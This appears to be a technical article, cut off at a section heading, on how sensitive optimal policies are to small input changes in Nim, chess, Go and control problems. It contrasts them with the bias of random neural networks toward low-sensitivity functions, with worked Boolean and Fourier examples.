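# Input Sensitivity of Optimal Policies and the Low-Sensitivity Bias of Neural Networks

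## Policies, random networks and how sensitivity is measured

A policy is a function that assigns an action to every situation. An optimal policy assigns an action that is best for some stated goal, and that action can change when the situation changes only slightly. In one of many chess examples, White has a king on h2, pawns on f2, g2 and h3, and a rook on e1. Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and a queen on a1. With White to move, rook to e8 is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. If the h7 pawn is on h6 instead, the king can escape to h7, so the check wins nothing and White's best move is to capture the queen.

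A neural network with random weights, by contrast, usually computes a function whose output rarely changes when one bit of the input changes, and much of that tendency survives training. It isn't obvious whether this biases training against systems that act optimally for a goal, or against systems that plan, because a sensitive function need not be complicated, and a short planning procedure can produce a very sensitive policy.

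### Policies, values and planners

The optimal-action function for a goal is the policy that gives, for every input, an action that is best for that goal. Closely tied to it is the value function, which gives the outcome of an input under best play from there on: in chess a win, a draw or a loss. A best action is any action that leads to a situation of highest value,

$$\pi^*(s)\in\arg\max_a V(s_a),$$

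where $s_a$ is the situation after action $a$ and $V$ measures the outcome for the player who chose it. The two functions can still differ a lot in how jumpy they are. In the position above, White wins with best play wherever Black's pawn stands, so the value is the same in both versions, while the quickest way to win is not. (Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, allows exact counts for both functions.)

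Researchers who study chess networks construct such pairs of positions on purpose. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the alteration must be small, leave the position valid, and keep the old best move legal but no longer best. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the alterations are adding or removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. An alteration counts only if the network's log-odds for the formerly correct move fall by at least 1.0 and its estimate of the position (probability of a win minus probability of a loss) drops by more than 0.1. A second network, the "sparring model", must hardly react, which screens out alterations that are too obvious. Because these filters rely on a network's evaluation of which move is best and discard every alteration that fails, the procedure does not estimate how often an arbitrary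 small change flips the best move.

A planner chooses actions by working out their consequences and comparing them against a goal. An optimal-action function specifies which action goes with each input, but not how a system arrives at that action, so a planner and a gigantic table with one entry per position can both compute it. Telling them apart requires examining how each one works internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They found that the network's internal activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large causal effect on its output. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this internal activity, to predict the best move two turns ahead, and it was 92% accurate in positions where Leela finds a single best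 line. This is good evidence that one trained network does some look-ahead, but it doesn't show that look-ahead is all the network does, or that it compares outcomes against a goal in any cleanly separable way.

### Networks as a map from weights to functions

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function it computes from inputs to outputs. Many different weight settings can produce the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the correspondence between weights and functions the parameter-function map. Their main example is a small network with 7 input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one output bit. Seven bits allow 128 different inputs, so the network's truth table, the list of its outputs for all inputs in order, is a string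 of 128 bits. There are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ such strings, and the network can express almost all of them.

Now draw the weights at random. Each function $f$ comes up with some probability

$$P(f)=\Pr_\theta(f_\theta=f),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $f_\theta$ for the function they produce. This distribution over functions is the network prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it by drawing up to $10^{10}$ weight settings and counting how often each function appeared. If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost surely never yield the same one twice. Instead some functions came up over and over. The frequencies followed a simple curve which, extended to all functions, spans about 39 orders of magnitude (an extrapolation, of course, since a sample of that size can only show about ten). Swapping Gaussian weights for uniform ones made very little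 difference.

Valle Pérez and colleagues connect the prior to training through an assumption they call informal: that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, is about equally likely to end at any of the weight settings that fit the training data. If so, a trained network is a draw from the prior, restricted to functions that agree with the data. Real training may well depart from this, so the prior gives only a first guess about trained networks.

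The functions that came up often were simple. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest program that produces the function's truth table. No program can compute it in general, so experiments use substitute measures. A constant function has a very short program. So does parity, the function that outputs 1 when a bit string has an odd number of ones, because the program only has to count the ones and check whether the total is odd. A truth table filled in by coin flips almost never has a program much shorter than the table.

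Valle Pérez and colleagues also report that a function's probability correlates with two measures of how strongly its output responds to changes in the input. The low-sensitivity bias is the tendency of a network prior, or of training, to favour functions of low sensitivity. It has been proved for feed-forward networks with random weights.

### Sensitivity at an input, and its average, extremes and profile

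Take inputs that are strings of $n$ bits and an output that is one bit; a function of this sort is a Boolean function. Write $x^{\oplus i}$ for the string $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. The sensitivity of $f$ at the input $x$ is the number of single-bit changes to $x$ that change the output,

$$s(f,x)=\#\{\,i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}.$$

Average sensitivity is the mean of $s(f,x)$ over all $2^n$ inputs. Maximum and minimum sensitivity are the largest and smallest values of $s(f,x)$. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole sensitivity profile $(K_0,K_1,\dots,K_n)$, where $K_j$ is the number of inputs with sensitivity exactly $j$.

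Three bits are enough to see all of this by hand.

Three-bit AND outputs 1 only on the input 111. Every flip at 111 changes the output, so the sensitivity there is 3. At 110, 101 and 011, only the flip that produces 111 changes the output, so the sensitivity is 1. No single flip produces 111 from the other four inputs, so their sensitivity is 0. The total is $3+1+1+1=6$, and the average over the 8 inputs is 0.75.

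The majority function on three bits outputs 1 when at least two of the bits are 1. At 000 and 111, no single flip changes the output, so the sensitivity is 0. Each of the other six inputs has a two-to-one split, and flipping either of the two majority bits changes the output, so the sensitivity is 2. The average sensitivity over all eight inputs is therefore (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

For parity every flip changes the output, on every input.

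| Function on three bits | Average | Minimum | Maximum | Profile $(K_0,K_1,K_2,K_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.75 | 0 | 3 | (4, 3, 0, 1) |
| Majority | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0, 6, 0) |
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 0, 8) |

AND has a lower average sensitivity than majority but a higher maximum sensitivity. Because the two measures can rank functions differently, calling a function "sensitive" means little without specifying the measure.

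For functions of three bits, average sensitivity can be pictured on a cube whose eight corners are the inputs and whose twelve edges join inputs that differ in one bit. If each corner is coloured by the function's output, the number of edges whose ends have different colours is three for AND, six for majority and twelve for parity. For functions of $n$ bits, the fraction of such edges equals the average sensitivity divided by $n$ (O'Donnell, 2021). Average sensitivity is also called total influence because it is the sum of the bits' influences, where the influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output on a random input. Each bit of three-bit majority has influence one half, so the total is 1.5.

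The profile becomes useful on longer inputs. For majority on 101 bits, a single flip can change the output only when the vote is 51 to 50. About 16% of inputs are this close, and each has sensitivity 51. The other 84% have sensitivity 0, so the average is about 8, a value that no input has. The function that copies the first bit has an average of only 1, but it has sensitivity 1 on every input, so there is no input where the output is safe against all single flips. Kövér and colleagues moved from the average to the profile because of this contrast, which matters for what a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) can learn.

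### The Fourier expansion

Average sensitivity has a second formula, which makes it much easier to compare with the things that theorists prove about networks. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, with $-1$ standing for a one, and write outputs the same way. Multiplying several bits together then gives their parity: the product is $-1$ exactly when an odd number of them are ones. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a set of lecture notes, proves that every function of $n$ such bits has exactly one expansion as a sum of these products,

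$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i ,$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the $n$ positions. This is the Fourier expansion. The number $\hat f(S)$ is a coefficient, equal to the average over all inputs of $f(x)$ times the parity of the bits in $S$, so it measures how well $f$ agrees with that parity. The degree of a term is $|S|$, the number of input bits multiplied together in it. If the outputs are $+1$ and $-1$, the squared coefficients add up to 1.

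The identity is then

$$\text{average sensitivity of } f=\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2 .$$

Because the squares add up to 1, average sensitivity is the average degree of the function's terms, weighted by those squares.

The proof uses, for each position $i$, half the difference between $f$ with $x_i=+1$ and $f$ with $x_i=-1$. This quantity is $\pm1$ where flipping bit $i$ changes the output and 0 where it doesn't, so the average of its square is the influence of bit $i$. Taking the half-difference deletes every term of the expansion that lacks $x_i$ and removes the factor $x_i$ from the rest, without changing their coefficients. The average of the square is therefore also the sum of $\hat f(S)^2$ over all sets $S$ that contain $i$. Summing over all $n$ positions counts each $\hat f(S)^2$ once for each member of $S$, or $|S|$ times.

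Three-bit majority makes a good check. Its expansion is

$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3 .$$

For example, the input 001 is $+1,+1,-1$ in the new notation, so the sum is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, which stands for the correct output, 0. All four squared coefficients are $\tfrac14$. Three of the terms have degree 1 and one has degree 3, so the identity gives $3\cdot\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot3=1.5$, which matches the count by hand. AND on three bits has a constant term of $\tfrac34$ and seven other terms with coefficients $\pm\tfrac14$, three of degree 1, three of degree 2 and one of degree 3, so the identity gives $\tfrac1{16}(3+6+3)=0.75$. Parity has a single term, of degree 3, so the identity gives 3.

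### Reference points for n bits

Average sensitivity ranges from 0, for a constant function, to $n$, for parity. The most useful reference point in between is a random function, whose truth table comes from coin flips. Any two neighbouring inputs then have different outputs with probability one half, so the average sensitivity is about $n/2$. For 7 bits this is 3.5, with a standard deviation across random functions of only about 0.17. Almost all of the roughly $10^{38}$ functions on 7 bits therefore have an average sensitivity close to 3.5, and a network that regularly produces functions well below that value is biased toward low sensitivity.

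| Function | Average sensitivity on $n$ bits | On 7 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| AND | $n\,2^{1-n}$ | 0.11 |
| Copy of one bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ for large $n$ | 2.19 |
| Random truth table | about $n/2$ | about 3.5 |
| Parity | $n$ | 7 |

Parity on a subset of $k$ bits has average sensitivity $k$. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) uses these sparse parities as the extreme case among functions that depend on at most $k$ bits.

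A preference for low sensitivity differs from a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. Treating them as the same gets parity wrong, because parity has a very short program but the highest possible sensitivity. A random truth table has no short program, yet its sensitivity is half that of parity.

How unbalanced a function is also limits its sensitivity. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of inputs that give the rarer output. Each of these inputs has at most $n$ neighbours with the other output, so the average sensitivity is at most $2\alpha n$. O'Donnell's textbook gives a lower bound of $2\alpha\log_2(1/\alpha)$, and the two bounds are equal for AND, where $\alpha=2^{-n}$. This matters for interpreting experiments because *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports that random weights favour functions that output 1 on very few inputs or on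 nearly all of them, and such functions have low average sensitivity regardless of their other properties. *Analysis of random Boolean networks using the average sensitivity* (2007) considers truth tables in which each entry is independently 1 with probability $p$. Two neighbouring inputs then have different outputs with probability $2p(1-p)$, so at $p=0.1$ the expected average sensitivity is $0.18n$, roughly a third of its value at $p=0.5$, even though the table has no pattern.

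### Frequency and degree

Many results about neural networks concern continuous inputs and are stated in terms of frequency. A well-behaved function on an interval is a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of times it goes up and down over a fixed length. A function made mostly of low-frequency waves changes slowly. Frequency is linked to sensitivity through slope, because higher-frequency waves are steeper. The wave $\sin(kx)$ has slope $k\cos(kx)$, so the mean square of its slope is $k^2$ times the mean square of the wave itself.

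The same relation holds exactly for bits, with degree in place of squared frequency. O'Donnell's textbook defines a discrete gradient, the list of the $n$ half-differences from the proof above, and its squared length at $x$ is the sensitivity at $x$. For the parity of the bits in $S$, the mean square of this gradient is $|S|$ times the mean square of the parity itself. Degree takes this role because a wave in several dimensions has a separate frequency along each axis, and the relevant quantity is the sum of their squares. A bit can take only two values, so its frequency is either 0 (the bit doesn't matter) or 1 (the bit flips the sign), and the sum of the squares is the number of bits that matter.

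Parity can be written as a wave. With bits as 0 and 1, the function $\cos(\pi(x_1+\dots+x_n))$ equals $+1$ when the number of ones is even and $-1$ when it is odd. Along the straight line from all zeros to all ones, this wave oscillates $n/2$ times, and the wave for the parity of a subset $S$ oscillates $|S|/2$ times. A bias toward low frequency on continuous inputs and a bias toward low degree on bits are therefore versions of the same thing, though a theorem about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

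### Policies with many actions, ties and encodings

The definition of sensitivity for single-bit outputs also applies to policies that choose from a longer list of actions. It is still the number of single-bit input changes that change the output, which is now the action. However, the average sensitivity of a random function depends on the number of actions. If the function picks uniformly among $m$ actions, two neighbouring inputs get the same action with probability only $1/m$, so the average sensitivity is $n(1-1/m)$. This is $0.5n$ for two actions and about $0.97n$ for 30. An optimal-action function with average sensitivity $0.6n$ would therefore be more sensitive than a random function if there were two actions, but much less sensitive if there were 30.

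To apply the Fourier identity to a policy, we define a function $f_a$ for each action $a$, with output $-1$ where the policy picks $a$ and $+1$ elsewhere. Whenever the policy's action changes, exactly two of these functions change, the one for the old action and the one for the new. The policy's average sensitivity is therefore half the sum of the average sensitivities of the $f_a$, and the identity applies to each $f_a$.

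Ties are harder to handle, because when several actions are equally good there is no single optimal-action function. In the chess position at the start, if White's goal is simply to win, then with the pawn on h7 both mate on e8 and capturing the queen are best moves, since a player with an extra rook also wins in the end. Capturing is also a best move with the pawn on h6, so a policy that captures in both positions is optimal and doesn't flip. The flip is unavoidable only if the goal is to win as fast as possible. If every action is equally good everywhere, the constant policy is optimal with sensitivity 0, and a policy that picks at random from the list of actions is also optimal, with sensitivity near $n$.

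When some inputs have several best actions, one can count only forced flips, meaning pairs of neighbouring inputs with no best action in common. This gives a lower bound on the sensitivity of every optimal policy, but the bound can be too low. Suppose one input has best actions $a$ and $b$, one of its neighbours has only $a$, and another has only $b$. Neither neighbouring pair forces a flip, yet any optimal policy must flip between the first input and one of these neighbours. Alternatively, one can fix a rule for breaking ties, but part of the measured sensitivity may then come from the rule.

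Sensitivity also depends on how an input is encoded as bits. Kövér and colleagues note that symbols that are not bits can always be given a binary encoding, but the choice of encoding can greatly change the sensitivity. In ordinary binary, the last bit determines whether a number is odd, so the function has average sensitivity 1. If the number is instead represented by the count of ones in a string of $n$ bits, the same function is parity, with sensitivity $n$. Binary notation also distorts the size of changes. Going from 8 counters to 7 changes four bits (1000 to 0111), while flipping a single bit can add or remove half of a large heap. In the chess example, an encoding with one bit for each combination of piece and square turns the pawn's step into two bit changes, one to clear h7 and one to fill h6. If the chosen move differs between the two positions, at least one of these bit changes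 must alter it. The sensitivity therefore doesn't vanish, but it may show up at an intermediate board that would never occur in play.

Most bit strings in such an encoding do not represent chess positions, for example because they have three white kings or none. Average sensitivity over all strings therefore depends mostly on the policy's behavior on these invalid strings, and it can be quite different from the average over legal positions or over positions that occur in actual games.

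The list of actions has the same problem. Suppose a delivery robot has to reach its charger. If its actions are north, south, east and west, the best action depends on where the robot and the charger are. If one of the actions is "take a step toward the charger", the optimal policy is constant, because whatever carries out the action now compares the positions and is sensitive to them instead.

Networks typically compute a numerical score for each action and output the action with the highest score. If two scores are nearly equal, the chosen action can change from one input to the next even though the scores vary smoothly, and choosing the wrong one of the two does little harm. In the chess pair, however, the old best move throws away a won game once the pawn is on h6, so a network that scores moves by how well they turn out must change some of its scores by a large amount in response to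 one pawn.

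## How sensitive optimal-action functions are

The two chess positions above show that a small change in the position can change the best move. Measuring this sensitivity across a whole optimal policy requires a game with a formula for the best move on every input, such as Nim. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. On each turn, a player removes at least one counter from a single heap and may take the whole heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

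### The nim-sum

Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, gave and proved a formula for which player can win at Nim. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one under the other, the player to move loses against correct play if every column has an even number of ones, and can win otherwise. The nim-sum is the binary number with a 1 for each column that has an odd number of ones and a 0 for every other column, so the lost boards are exactly those with nim-sum zero. Bouton's example is heaps of 9, 5 and 12, or 1001, 0101 and 1100. Three columns have two ones and the other has none, so the player to move loses.

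The proof has two parts. First, no move leads from a zero nim-sum to another zero nim-sum. Once the other heaps are fixed, only one size of the remaining heap makes every column even, and a move changes that size. Second, a player who faces a nonzero nim-sum can always leave a zero one. The player finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap with a 1 in it, changes that 1 to 0 and sets the digits to its right so that the other columns are even. This makes the heap smaller whatever the later digits are, so the move is legal. If someone takes 2 from the 9 in Bouton's example, leaving 7, 5 and 12, the winning reply cuts the 12 down to 2. The empty board has nim-sum zero, so a player who leaves zero every time eventually takes the last counter.

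The first half of the proof, which will be useful again below, shows that two boards that differ in exactly one heap cannot both be lost for the player to move.

### A best move that is a parity

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, use a board with one heap of 2 and $N$ heaps of 1, where $N$ might be 100. Each of the $N$ smaller heaps has either 0 or 1 counters left, so an input that still has the heap of 2 can be written as a string of $N$ bits.

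Only the heap of 2 has a 1 in the twos column, so that column is always odd and the player to move can always win. The winning move must be in that heap, since no other move makes the column even, and it must leave an even number of single counters. The only winning move is to take 2 when the number of singles is even and 1 when it is odd. After that, each turn removes exactly one counter, so the player who left an even number takes the last.

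Adding or removing any one of the singles reverses the winning move, so the optimal-action function is parity on $N$ bits. Its sensitivity is $N$ at every input, the maximum possible. There are no ties, so no tie-breaking rule can lower this sensitivity. The value function has sensitivity 0 because the player to move can win on all $2^N$ boards.

Once a player takes a counter from the heap of 2, the situation reverses. Every heap then holds 0 or 1 counters, so each turn removes exactly one and neither player can influence the outcome. The player to move wins exactly when the number of counters is odd, so the value function is parity, but every legal move is equally good. A policy that always takes the leftmost remaining counter is therefore optimal, and its action depends only on where that counter is. If the counter is in place $j$, changing any of the first $j$ places alters the action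 and changing later places does not, so the sensitivity is $j$. Half of all boards have $j=1$, a quarter have $j=2$ and so on, which gives an average just under 2 however long the row is. Even this sensitivity comes from the rules, since a player can't take a counter that isn't there. Zhou and Riis describe choosing the best move on all these boards as a parity problem, but strictly that is true only while the heap of 2 is intact.

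### Win and loss on larger heaps

In Nim with five heaps of up to 7 counters, each heap size needs 3 bits, so an input has 15 bits. The position is lost for the player to move when each of the three bit columns has an even number of 1s, which happens for one board in eight.

At a lost board, any single-bit change makes one column odd and turns the loss into a win, so the sensitivity is 15. At a won board, a single-bit change produces a loss only if exactly one column is odd and the change falls in that column. Three boards in eight have exactly one odd column, and each of them has sensitivity 5, one for each heap's bit in the column. The other four in eight have two or three odd columns and sensitivity 0. The average is

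$$\tfrac18\cdot15+\tfrac38\cdot5+\tfrac48\cdot0=3.75 .$$

The Fourier expansion gives the same number quickly. The losing condition is an AND of three column parities, each on five bits. Its expansion is that of three-bit AND with every degree multiplied by five, so its average sensitivity is five times that of three-bit AND, or 5 × 0.75 = 3.75.

The win/loss function of Nim has an average sensitivity of 3.75 out of 15, half the average of about 7.5 for a random function with evenly split outputs. The difference is entirely due to the rarity of losses, which make up only an eighth of the boards. A random function with that share of the rarer output would average $2\cdot\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac78\cdot15\approx3.28$, and the upper bound for that share, twice the share times the number of bits, is 3.75. Nim's function reaches this bound because no two lost boards are neighbours.

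In Nim, two won boards that differ in only one heap never share a winning move. Suppose some move, say "take 3 from the second heap", won on both. The two resulting boards would still differ in only that heap, and both would be lost for the opponent. Bouton's proof shows that two lost boards cannot differ in only one heap. Every single-bit change to a Nim board therefore either changes who wins or requires a different winning move.

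In Nim with five heaps of up to seven counters, an average of 3.75 of the 15 possible single-bit changes to a position alter who wins. The other 11.25 lead from one winning position to another, and no move is optimal in both, so every optimal policy has an average sensitivity of at least 11.25, however it breaks ties. A policy that picked at random among the 35 conceivable moves (one to seven counters from any of the five heaps) would have an average sensitivity of about 14.6.

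| Bits per heap, five heaps | Share of boards lost | Win/loss function | Random function with the same share | Any optimal policy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (10 in all) | 1/4 | 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 3 (15) | 1/8 | 3.75 | 3.28 | 11.25 |
| 4 (20) | 1/16 | 2.5 | 2.34 | 17.5 |
| 6 (30) | 1/64 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 29.06 |

As the heaps grow, losses become rarer and the value function gets closer to constant on average, while the optimal action comes to depend on nearly every bit at nearly every input. In the last row, fewer than one of the 30 bits changes the result on average, but about 29 change the move the winner has to make. On each of the rare lost boards, however, flipping any one of the 30 bits changes the result.

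The figures for the action depend on how one names the moves. Suppose we name a move by what it leaves ("leave 2 counters in the fourth heap") instead of what it takes ("take 3 from the fourth heap"). Two won boards that differ only in the fourth heap can then share a winning move, because the size to leave there depends only on the other heaps. For five heaps of 3 bits, the lower bound falls from 11.25 to 6.875, which is still nearly twice the figure for the value. The renaming makes no difference on the board with the heap of 2, because the changes happen in the other heaps.

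Zhou and Riis call another consequence of the column rule statistical neutrality. If one heap is hidden and its size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7, exactly one of the eight sizes makes the board lost, whatever the visible heaps are. Seeing four of five heaps therefore gives no information about who is winning. They contrast this with chess and Go, where a partial view of the board usually correlates with the full evaluation. For example, a chess player who is a queen ahead on the visible half of the board is usually ahead overall.

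Other impartial games can be as sensitive as Nim. In an impartial game, both players have the same moves available from any position, unlike in chess, where each player moves only their own pieces. For impartial games in which the player who can't move loses, the Sprague–Grundy theorem assigns each position a number, the smallest non-negative integer not assigned to any position one move away, and a position with number $g$ behaves like a Nim heap of size $g$. When a position splits into regions that don't interact, their numbers combine by nim-sum. If a change to one region changes its number, every winning move in the other regions stops winning, however far away those regions are on the board. For example, some positions in Sprouts, a pencil game of joining dots with lines, consist of isolated copies of one pattern with the number 3, and these play exactly like Nim with heaps of 3.

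### Chess

Chess has a counterpart to Nim's lost boards called zugzwang, in which a player would be fine if they could skip a turn, but every legal move makes their position worse. For example, White could have a king on d6 and a pawn on c7 against a black king on c8. If Black is to move, the only legal move is king to b7, White replies king to d7, and the pawn becomes a queen. If White is to move, the pawn cannot advance, and the only way to keep it protected is king to c6, which draws by stalemate because Black has no legal move. The pieces are in the same places in both cases, so flipping the one input bit that encodes whose turn it is changes the value from a win for White to a draw.

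Zhou and Riis reproduce Nim inside chess. Whoever has to move on one side of their board loses, so both players want to move on the other side. The pawns there act as Nim heaps of three and two counters, with at most two counters taken per move. White wins by pushing the c-pawn from c3 to c4 and loses by pushing the a-pawn from a2 to a4. Milder forms of this occur in real endgames, where few pieces are left and the number of spare moves matters. Such positions are very rare in the middle of the game, when a player almost always has a harmless move.

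Changing a piece instead of the turn produces what problem composers call twins. A composer moves, adds, removes or replaces one piece and sets the same task again, such as mate in two. According to OzProblems, a chess problem website, "each simple change leads to a significantly different solution". Composers have long made twins, so one-piece changes that alter the solution are plentiful enough to collect. But twins don't show how common such changes are, and neither do the filtered pairs that researchers build to study chess networks.

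There seems to be no published measurement of how often moving one piece changes the best move in chess, though it would be quite feasible to make one for small endings. Endgame tablebases list the result and the number of moves to reach it for every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, and by 2005 they covered all endings with up to six pieces, including kings. One could take each position, shift one piece by one square, and count how often the original and changed positions have no best move in common. The answer would again depend on whether the goal is to win or to win quickly. With king and queen against a lone king, most moves keep the win, but far fewer lead to the quickest mate.

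### Ladders and shortest paths

Sometimes a change far from where the player has to act flips the optimal action. In Go, players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and a group of stones is captured when it has no empty neighbouring points. In a ladder, the attacker keeps reducing a group to its last empty neighbour, the defender keeps extending by one stone, and the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. If the chase reaches the edge, the group is captured. If the defender already has a stone in the way, the group connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker with a string of weak stones. One defending stone near the opposite corner can therefore determine whether starting the ladder is the best move or a serious mistake.

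Suppose the ladder's path takes up a diagonal band of $k$ points. Ignoring the attacker's stones there, the ladder works exactly when all $k$ points are free of defending stones, so its outcome is an AND of $k$ conditions. When the band is empty, the sensitivity is $k$, which is several dozen for a ladder that crosses most of the board. The sensitivity falls to 1 when the band contains one defending stone, because only removing that stone changes the outcome, and to 0 when it contains two or more.

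Shortest-path problems with two routes have the same structure. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in 10 steps through a left corridor or in 12 through a right one. A wall across any square of the left corridor changes the best first step from left to right, while a wall in the right corridor changes nothing. The value function changes little when the left corridor is blocked, since the trip gets only two steps longer.

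Path planning can also produce parity. Suppose a robot must enter one of two side-by-side corridors and can't turn back. One corridor ends at its charger and the other at a dead end. Along the way are $N$ junctions, and at each one a movable wall determines whether the corridors continue straight or swap sides using a bridge. The right entrance depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so moving any one of the $N$ walls changes the optimal first step. The length of the trip stays the same, just as the heap of 2 guaranteed a win throughout.

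### Simple dynamics and exponentially many pieces

When the input is a real number, simple rules can also produce an optimal policy that switches often between actions. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment with two actions and a state $s$ between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles the state and drops the whole-number part. Action 1 does the same and also adds $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. Each step gives a reward of 1 if the state is at least one half, and action 1 carries a small penalty.

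In binary it is easy to see what the best policy does. Doubling shifts all the digits of $s$ one place to the left, and being at least one half means that the first digit is 1. Action 1 adds a 1 in the $H$-th place after the shift. The agent therefore edits a digit that will pay off only when it arrives at the front, many steps later. It should take action 1 when the digit about to move into the $H$-th place is 0, and leave things alone when it is 1:

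$$\pi^*(s)=1 \text{ exactly when digit } H+1 \text{ of } s \text{ is } 0 .$$

That digit alternates between 0 and 1 across $2^{H+1}$ equal intervals. With $H=10$ the policy has 2,048 pieces, each about 0.0005 wide, although the rule for the next state has at most three pieces for each action. Dong and colleagues also proved that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially in $H$, so a network of fixed depth whose width grows only polynomially in $H$ can't express one.

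The agent needs fewer pieces if it looks ahead at run time. If it simulates $k$ steps with the simple transition rule and then uses a stored estimate of future reward, an estimate with $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces is enough for optimal play. Each additional step of look-ahead therefore halves the required number.

To test whether this result depends on a contrived environment, Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 environments with random piecewise linear dynamics of at most four pieces and a horizon of 10 steps. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% had more than 1,000. These environments are all simple and one-dimensional. In realistic simulated tasks, including a humanoid body, a robot hand turning a cube and several robot-arm benchmarks, they found no optimal policy that seemed too complex for a sufficiently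 large network. They also note that the dynamics can be harder to express than the best policy if part of the state moves in a complicated way but never affects the reward.

Their theorem's implications for sensitivity depend on how the state is encoded. If the state is a real number, moving it by 0.0005 flips the action. If the state is a list of binary digits, the optimal policy outputs the inverse of one digit, so it has sensitivity 1 on every input. The policy therefore has exponentially many pieces as a function on the number line, but as a function of bits it is one of the least sensitive functions that aren't nearly constant.

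### Smooth policies and ties

Many control problems have gentle optimal policies. Take a cart at distance $x$ from its target, let the action $u$ move it to $x+u$, and charge $x^2+u^2$ at every step. If the future cost from $x$ is $p\,x^2$, then the best action minimises $u^2+p(x+u)^2$, which gives

$$u=-\frac{p}{1+p}\,x .$$

Substituting this into the cost gives $p=1+\frac{p}{1+p}$, so $p^2=p+1$ and $p\approx1.618$. The optimal action is $u\approx-0.618\,x$. Shifting the cart by a centimetre changes the action by about 6 millimetres, wherever the cart is.

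If the cart can only go left, stay put or go right, the best action has to change abruptly somewhere. A sensible controller switches at just two places, and the two actions are equally good at each, so switching slightly too early or too late does little harm. In Nim, by contrast, getting the parity wrong on the heap-of-2 board turns a certain win into a certain loss.

Evidence on realistic control tasks is indirect. In *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, Li and Pathak (2021) gave networks an input layer of sine and cosine waves with an adjustable range of frequencies. Favouring low frequencies made learning more efficient on a standard suite of simulated bodies, moderately when the network received the body's state and greatly when it received images. Most of the benefit came from the part of the system that estimates future reward. Li and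 Pathak attribute the benefit to noise in the training targets, which they say has higher frequency than the true values. If so, the true values are smoother than the noise but not necessarily smooth, and the explanation concerns values, not actions. They also report cases in which favouring high frequencies led to fast learning.

Ties between actions remove sensitivity in a different way, because an optimal policy can choose whichever tied action is simplest. On the empty board in noughts and crosses, all nine first moves lead to a draw with best play. In Nim, every move from a losing position loses against best play.

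### All inputs and the inputs that occur in play

The averages so far weight every input equally, but a player meets only some inputs. Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position that can arise. A champion may steer every game into the small set of positions it plays well.

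A champion that plays perfectly from a fixed starting position can have a much less sensitive policy than an expert that plays perfectly on every board. Suppose every game starts from the full row, with a heap of 2 and 100 singles. If the champion moves first, it takes 2, which leaves only singles, and its later moves don't matter. If it moves second, the opponent has either touched the heap of 2, which also leaves only singles, or taken a single, in which case the champion has to take 1 from the heap. So the champion needs only a simple rule: take 2 from the heap if all 100 singles are there, and take 1 if any is missing. This rule is an AND, and its average sensitivity over all $2^{100}$ boards is about $1.6\times10^{-28}$. The expert's rule is parity, with an average sensitivity of 100. The two rules agree on all 101 boards with a heap of 2 that the champion can face, but on only half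 of the boards overall. If the champion sometimes takes a single by mistake, or its training games start from random positions, it will face boards with several singles missing, and the simple rule will start to lose.

The outcome of a ladder in Go is more sensitive in many real games than it is on average. Over all ways of filling a band of 50 points with or without defending stones, its average sensitivity is practically zero, because a randomly filled band almost always contains several stones, so adding or removing one rarely changes the outcome. But many ladders in real games come up early, when the far side of the board is nearly empty and a single stone matters most. Something similar probably holds for chess. If the pieces were placed at random, one side would often be so far ahead that a small change made no difference to the result, while strong players tend to reach balanced positions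 in which a single pawn can decide the game.

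## Why random feed-forward networks compute low-sensitivity functions

Parity on 100 bits, the expert's policy on the Nim board with 100 single counters, has sensitivity 100 at every input. When a network of the most common kind, with random weights, picks one of two moves from the same 100 bits, only about 6 of the 100 possible single-bit changes flip its choice, averaged over inputs and networks. This follows from a short calculation based on the fact that wide networks give strongly correlated outputs to two inputs that share most of their bits.

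### Wide random networks as Gaussian processes

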